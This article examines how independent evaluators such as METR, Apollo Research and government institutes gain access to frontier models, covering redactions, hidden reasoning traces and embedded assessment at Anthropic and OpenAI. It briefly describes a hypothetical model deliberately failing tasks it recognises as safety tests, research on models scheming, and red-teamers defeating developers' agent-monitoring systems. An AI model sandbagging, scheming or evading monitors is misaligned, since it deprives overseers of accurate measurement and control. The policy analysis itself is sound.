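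The claim that defences against distillation block evaluators is an inference, not an established fact. In its February post, Anthropic does not name any evaluator that it blocked as a suspected distiller. The closest documented case is OpenAI's loss of access to Claude in August 2025, but Anthropic said then that it accepted benchmarking. The suspensions that Longpre and colleagues described came before the dispute over DeepSeek.

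An evaluator would find it harder to notice altered answers, such as the shallower reasoning that the security agencies suggested for suspected distillers.

The model in the example might normally solve 60% of tasks, but only 40% with shallower reasoning, and the developer's software might flag the account after 30,000 calls. An evaluator who tested the five settings in order would then measure 60% for the first, 50% for the second and 40% for the other three. They would report an average of 46% and wrongly conclude that the settings made a large difference. In a test of dangerous abilities, the model would look safer than it was. Running the tasks in random order would remove the false difference between settings, but not the low average.

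### Does the refusal make sense for testers?

| Question | The *Times* and ChatGPT | Southen and Midjourney | A benchmark run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Was the material public or behind an account? | Behind OpenAI's service | Behind an account | Behind an account |
| Did the taker agree to terms or see a refusal? | OpenAI said the prompts broke its terms | Midjourney repeatedly suspended the account | The evaluator accepted terms that allow API calls but forbid training competitors |
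| Was expression or behaviour copied? | The *Times* looked for its own articles | Southen looked for images that copied other people's work | The evaluator records behaviour to measure it |
| Does the result compete with its source? | No | No | No, unless someone trains a rival on the published answers |
| Who can enforce a refusal? | OpenAI, by closing accounts or going to court | Midjourney, by closing accounts | The developer, by blocking the run or secretly changing the answers |

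None of these testers built a competing product, so the commercial argument for the output clause hardly applies to them. Developers have a better reason to restrict tests of safeguards, because a working jailbreak is as useful to a criminal as to a researcher. That reason supports rules on handling and publishing findings, such as those in the European code, but not suspending an artist who showed that an image generator copied other people's work.

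Registration would solve much of the benchmark problem, because a developer that knew an evaluator's API key and timetable could exempt the run from its distillation defences. But the developer would then also know which requests came from the evaluator, and could treat them better than requests from the public. The evaluator could check for this by repeating a small part of the test from an unregistered account and comparing the scores, as long as the developer did not treat that account as fraudulent.

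## Evaluators admitted by the developers

In October 2026 Anthropic gave laptops and office space to six employees of METR, a non-profit in Berkeley, California, that tests advanced AI models. They can now see roughly what Anthropic's own risk staff see, and they need not worry that software built to catch distillers will flag them by mistake. Anthropic invited these six, but it has not invited most people who want to test Claude.

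### METR inside Anthropic

Anthropic said in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it wanted to be publicly accountable but could not publish everything that bears on safety. Some of it would help malicious actors, and some, such as details of training, is commercially sensitive. The company therefore shows the evidence to outsiders, who publish their conclusions. Anthropic compared them to the examiners who work inside large banks.

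METR will publish its own assessments of Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices, and Anthropic cannot veto them. Anthropic can require METR to remove information in a few categories fixed in advance, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of how its models are built. Anthropic decides what falls into those categories, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, as long as it does not reveal the removed information.

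Anthropic does not pay METR. The non-profit is funded mainly by donations, refuses gifts from employees of the leading AI companies and has never accepted funding from the companies themselves, although it uses "significant free tokens" from them, as METR discloses. It received commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026, according to METR's *Updates*, so it could probably buy its own tokens. But access to unreleased models and internal safety reports is not for sale, and Anthropic's control over that access gives it more influence over METR than the free tokens do.

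Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called in September for every leading developer to give embedded evaluators "ongoing" access, so Anthropic presents this as a standing arrangement. Its other evaluators, which include the biological-risk specialist SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, get less access and narrower rights to publish. Anthropic was also in early talks with Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-weight models.

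Accenture is an odd choice for an independent evaluator. Anthropic says evaluators should not hold shares in the company they assess or depend on it financially. In *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Anthropic said that it and Accenture each expected to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation over five years. Accenture's business is helping companies adopt AI, so it has less reason than METR to publish unfavorable findings about a leading model. Anthropic conceded that nobody had yet agreed on what embedded evaluators should see, how they should report or who should fund them. It plans to propose by 15 December how governments could support them.

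### OpenAI's four assessors

OpenAI followed in mid-November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo Research tests whether models deceive their users, while Transluce and Goodfire develop tools for studying what happens inside a model. Each organisation has agreed the scope of its work with OpenAI. They publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

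Four assessors are harder to influence than one, and they bring different skills. But an assessor who works within an agreed scope may miss problems outside it. Delaying a warning can also do nearly as much harm as redacting it, because developers now replace their models every few months and customers may have stopped using the model by the time the warning appears.

Some of this work would be impossible from outside, because customers with an API key have no access to the systems that developers use to monitor their own AI agents. In October a METR employee and a researcher from Redwood Research, another safety group, reported on three weeks spent trying to defeat OpenAI's monitoring system. They found several new vulnerabilities. A METR employee had spent three weeks on the same exercise at Anthropic earlier in the year, with similar results.

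### Government institutes and rivals

OpenAI says it has let outsiders test early versions of its models since GPT-4. It told the Future of Life Institute (2025), a non-profit that surveys developers' safety practices, that the testers of its o3 model included the American and British AI safety institutes, METR, Apollo Research and Pattern Labs, a security company. OpenAI gave them early versions of o3 as well as the versions it was considering for release.

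A government institute has no product to protect and does not depend on developers for business, but it answers to a government that may want the country's AI companies to succeed. The US government has defended OpenAI in court and warned about Chinese distillers, which shows how closely its interests can match the companies'.

Competitors have the opposite bias. In the summer of 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic ran their internal safety tests on each other's released models. OpenAI published its results on 27 August, in a post preserved by Longterm Wiki, and called the exercise the first of its kind. VentureBeat reported that reasoning models generally resisted jailbreaks and that OpenAI's o3 was better aligned than Claude Opus 4, meaning it behaved more as its developer and users intended. Anthropic thought such tests worked better when companies compared notes, because no single team could think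 of every useful scenario.

Rivals know where to look for flaws, and OpenAI and Anthropic had little reason to be gentle with each other. But the arrangement depended on goodwill. By the time OpenAI published its results, Anthropic had already withdrawn OpenAI's ordinary access to Claude over a suspected breach of terms.

### What a hidden reasoning trace conceals

OpenAI first hid its models' reasoning when it released o1 in September 2024. In *Learning to Reason with LLMs* (2024), it gave three reasons: user experience, competitive advantage and the wish to monitor the model through its reasoning. It argued that the reasoning is useful for monitoring only if the company has not trained the model to make it look acceptable. OpenAI did not want to show customers this unfiltered text, so it gave them a model-written summary. It admitted that the decision had disadvantages.

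Distillation, which fell under competitive advantage, was therefore only part of the reason. But the policy kept outsiders from seeing the text that OpenAI itself considered valuable for catching a model that manipulates people.

Suppose a model fails 60 of 100 tasks in a test of hacking ability. An evaluator who sees only the answers would report a score of 40%. An evaluator who can also read the model's reasoning finds that it lacked the skill in 45 of the failed tasks and ran into a fault in the test software in 10. In the other five, it wrote that the task looked like a safety test and then gave a wrong answer on purpose. Without the software faults and deliberate failures, the model might have solved up to 55 tasks. The five deliberate failures are the most worrying result.

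In December 2024, Apollo Research tested six leading models for scheming, which means pursuing a goal while hiding it from the people in charge. Apollo reported in *Scheming research* that several could do this when researchers strongly pushed them towards a goal. OpenAI acknowledged in its report on o1 that Apollo had access only to summaries of that model's reasoning.

A summary of a model's reasoning may leave out the sentence an evaluator needs. Student models learned less from summaries of Claude's reasoning than from the full traces. Evaluators who see only summaries probably lose something too, though nobody has published a comparable experiment with evaluators. Full traces can also be incomplete, because a model's behavior can depend on reasons that don't appear in them.

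The companies have since shown their models' reasoning traces to a few outsiders. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the raw reasoning. Developers that sign the European code of practice have promised the same access to the evaluators they admit. Other researchers usually get only a summary of the reasoning. They can, however, download DeepSeek's open-weight models and read everything the models write, so in this respect outsiders can examine these Chinese models more thoroughly than Claude or GPT.

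Developers have some reason to be careful even with honest evaluators. *s1* reports a large improvement in a model trained on only 1,000 reasoning traces, and a large evaluation produces many more than that. A thief might also find it easier to break into a small non-profit than into OpenAI. METR disclosed two security incidents in 2026: attackers stole an API key for public models, and later they probed its systems for weaknesses. METR believes they reached nothing sensitive. These risks are a reason to require secure storage and limit the number of traces, but a weak reason to refuse a university that could meet the same conditions as METR.

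### What else evaluators say they need

The evaluators want more than the traces of a nearly finished model. METR argued in January 2025 that models can be dangerous before their release because developers use them internally first. Apollo Research wants outsiders to assess training runs as well as finished models.

Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, said at a conference in October that evaluators also need the right expertise and consistent methods, because otherwise nobody can compare their results. Repeating a test may require the model's weights. She added that a weaker model can outperform a stronger one if the software around it is better. An evaluator who tests only the model could therefore underestimate what the product people use can do.

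### What METR knew that the public did not

METR's review of one section of Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) is a good test of what private access adds, because the report exists in a public version and a fuller internal one. The section concerns misalignment, meaning a model that pursues aims its developer did not intend. Anthropic argued that its models were unlikely to have strong hidden abilities and that it was very unlikely to have missed severe misalignment. It did not expect much harm from the misalignment it knew about, and it concluded that the risk of catastrophe was low.

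Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, checked this argument for METR against the internal version. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right about the risk, but they based this mainly on the models' limited abilities and less on the company's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that their own methods would detect a higher risk.

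Based on examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, they also concluded that its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. An outsider with only that version could not have known this. METR was able to warn readers without revealing the examples.

The review still rested on an internal report that Anthropic wrote, and the reviewers had none of the access that the embedded team has since received. If the report left something out, they could not have known. Anthropic could also have vetoed the review. The company made no redactions, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions.

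A larger assessment followed in November, on how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, compared what the public and private versions of the risk report said about this. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI had made research significantly faster, but "not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, it gave a central estimate just under two and added that it might plausibly have exceeded that. Using figures in the private version, METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 on one of Anthropic's main indicators and thought "roughly two" would have been more informative. Anthropic's public statement was defensible, but a reader would have taken it to mean well short of double.

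In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that Anthropic's mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's own early-warning threshold.

METR judged that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but METR would not have been surprised if the figure were 1.3 or 3 times as fast. Outsiders cannot easily narrow that range. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that the evaluators had found most informative, to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers".

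Anthropic's concern is reasonable, since a description of how it speeds up research would be valuable to a competitor. Developers give a similar reason for hiding reasoning traces. But a developer that fears copying can justify withholding almost any detail of its work. METR wrote that readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal". Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions made the work harder to check.

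Anthropic's terms for METR varied considerably between projects in autumn 2026. The table also includes the tests METR (2026) ran before the release of Claude Mythos 5.1.

| Project | What METR saw | What Anthropic could do to the text |
|---|---|---|
| Tests of Mythos 5.1, published in September | Scores on 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire, an interview and ten business days of API access with visible reasoning | Review and edit it, though METR approved the final version |
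| Misalignment review, published on 20 October | The internal risk report | Veto or redact it |
| Research-speed assessment, published on 5 November | Scores of unreleased models, training metrics and interviews with staff, from 12 August to 29 October | Redact anything non-public |
| Embedded team, announced on 15 October | Roughly what Anthropic's own risk staff see | Redact within fixed categories |

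The embedded team has the best terms. But Anthropic was still using the broader right to redact in November, so METR's first reports under the new terms will show how much readers can see when redactions are limited to fixed categories.

### The company chooses its examiner

In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argued before the team moved in that METR was not independent, had too few staff and held only authority that Anthropic could take away. METR itself had disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a building with some of them. Gyges wrote that METR would probably have to withdraw over conflicts of interest if its staff who deal with Anthropic had to be as independent as financial auditors.

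In May 2026, METR reviewed an earlier report in which Anthropic claimed a very low risk that Claude Opus 4.6 would cause a catastrophe by automating research (METR, 2026). METR wrote that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. The report's evidence included a small staff survey in which Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR agreed with the conclusion only because of other evidence, including its own tests. Anthropic invited METR into its offices five months later, so it was not looking only for favorable reviewers.

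In May, October and November, however, METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe was low. Anthropic has not yet had to decide how to treat an evaluator that says a valuable new model is too dangerous to use. A bank cannot dismiss its examiner for reaching an unwelcome conclusion, because examiners have a legal right to be there. METR has no such right, and this is the strongest part of Gyges's case.

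By choosing their evaluators, developers also determine which questions get asked. METR studies whether people could lose control of AI systems, which doesn't help a newspaper that suspects that a model has stored its articles, or an artist in Southen's position. Rivals have reason to exaggerate a competitor's flaws, so a developer can fairly keep them out of its offices, but their tests of released models were useful in 2025.

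Researchers in China have the least chance of getting access. Anthropic does not sell access to Claude there, so a safety researcher at a Shanghai university cannot run an ordinary benchmark without breaking its rules. Anthropic's fears about distillation and the Chinese military are stronger reasons to keep them away from hidden reasoning and internal systems than to stop a named academic from measuring how often Claude gives dangerous advice. Anthropic could allow those measurements through a monitored account with a modest usage limit.

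| Question | METR inside Anthropic | The 2025 cross-tests | An uninvited researcher and hidden reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Was the material public or behind an account? | Internal documents and tools | Released models, behind accounts | Hidden even from paying customers |
| Did the taker agree to terms or see a refusal? | METR accepted terms on redaction | Both companies agreed to the tests | The developer refuses anyone it has not admitted |
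| Was expression or behaviour copied? | METR studies behaviour and internal records | Each company measured the other's models | The researcher wants the text in order to explain behaviour |
| Does the result compete with its source? | No | No, though the companies do | No, unless someone trains a rival on the traces |
| Who can enforce a refusal? | Anthropic, by redacting or ending access | Either company, by withdrawing access | The developer, by showing only a summary |

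### Auditors by the end of the year

Outside assessment is starting to become a duty for AI developers. In the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, signed with President Trump on 29 September 2026, companies pledged to work with independent external auditors or evaluators. On 3 December the White House said that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to set up internal safety teams and to hire outside auditors by 31 December, Reuters reported. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

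The accord is voluntary, and the companies will hire their auditors a month before those standards are due. An auditor starting in December will have to agree with its client on what counts as a failure. Still, the accord covers companies that have been less open than Anthropic and OpenAI, such as SpaceX, whose subsidiary xAI is not a member of the Frontier Model Forum.

Congress is considering stronger measures. *The strongest AI bills yet*, published by the newsletter Transformer in December, describes three proposals that would each create a regulator in the Commerce Department and set up evaluations. None is law. The SAFE AI Act, so far a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies. This would meet Gyges's main objection if the government chose the evaluators and the companies could not dismiss them. The evaluators would still see secrets they could not publish,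 so the public would have to trust a government office as it now has to trust METR.
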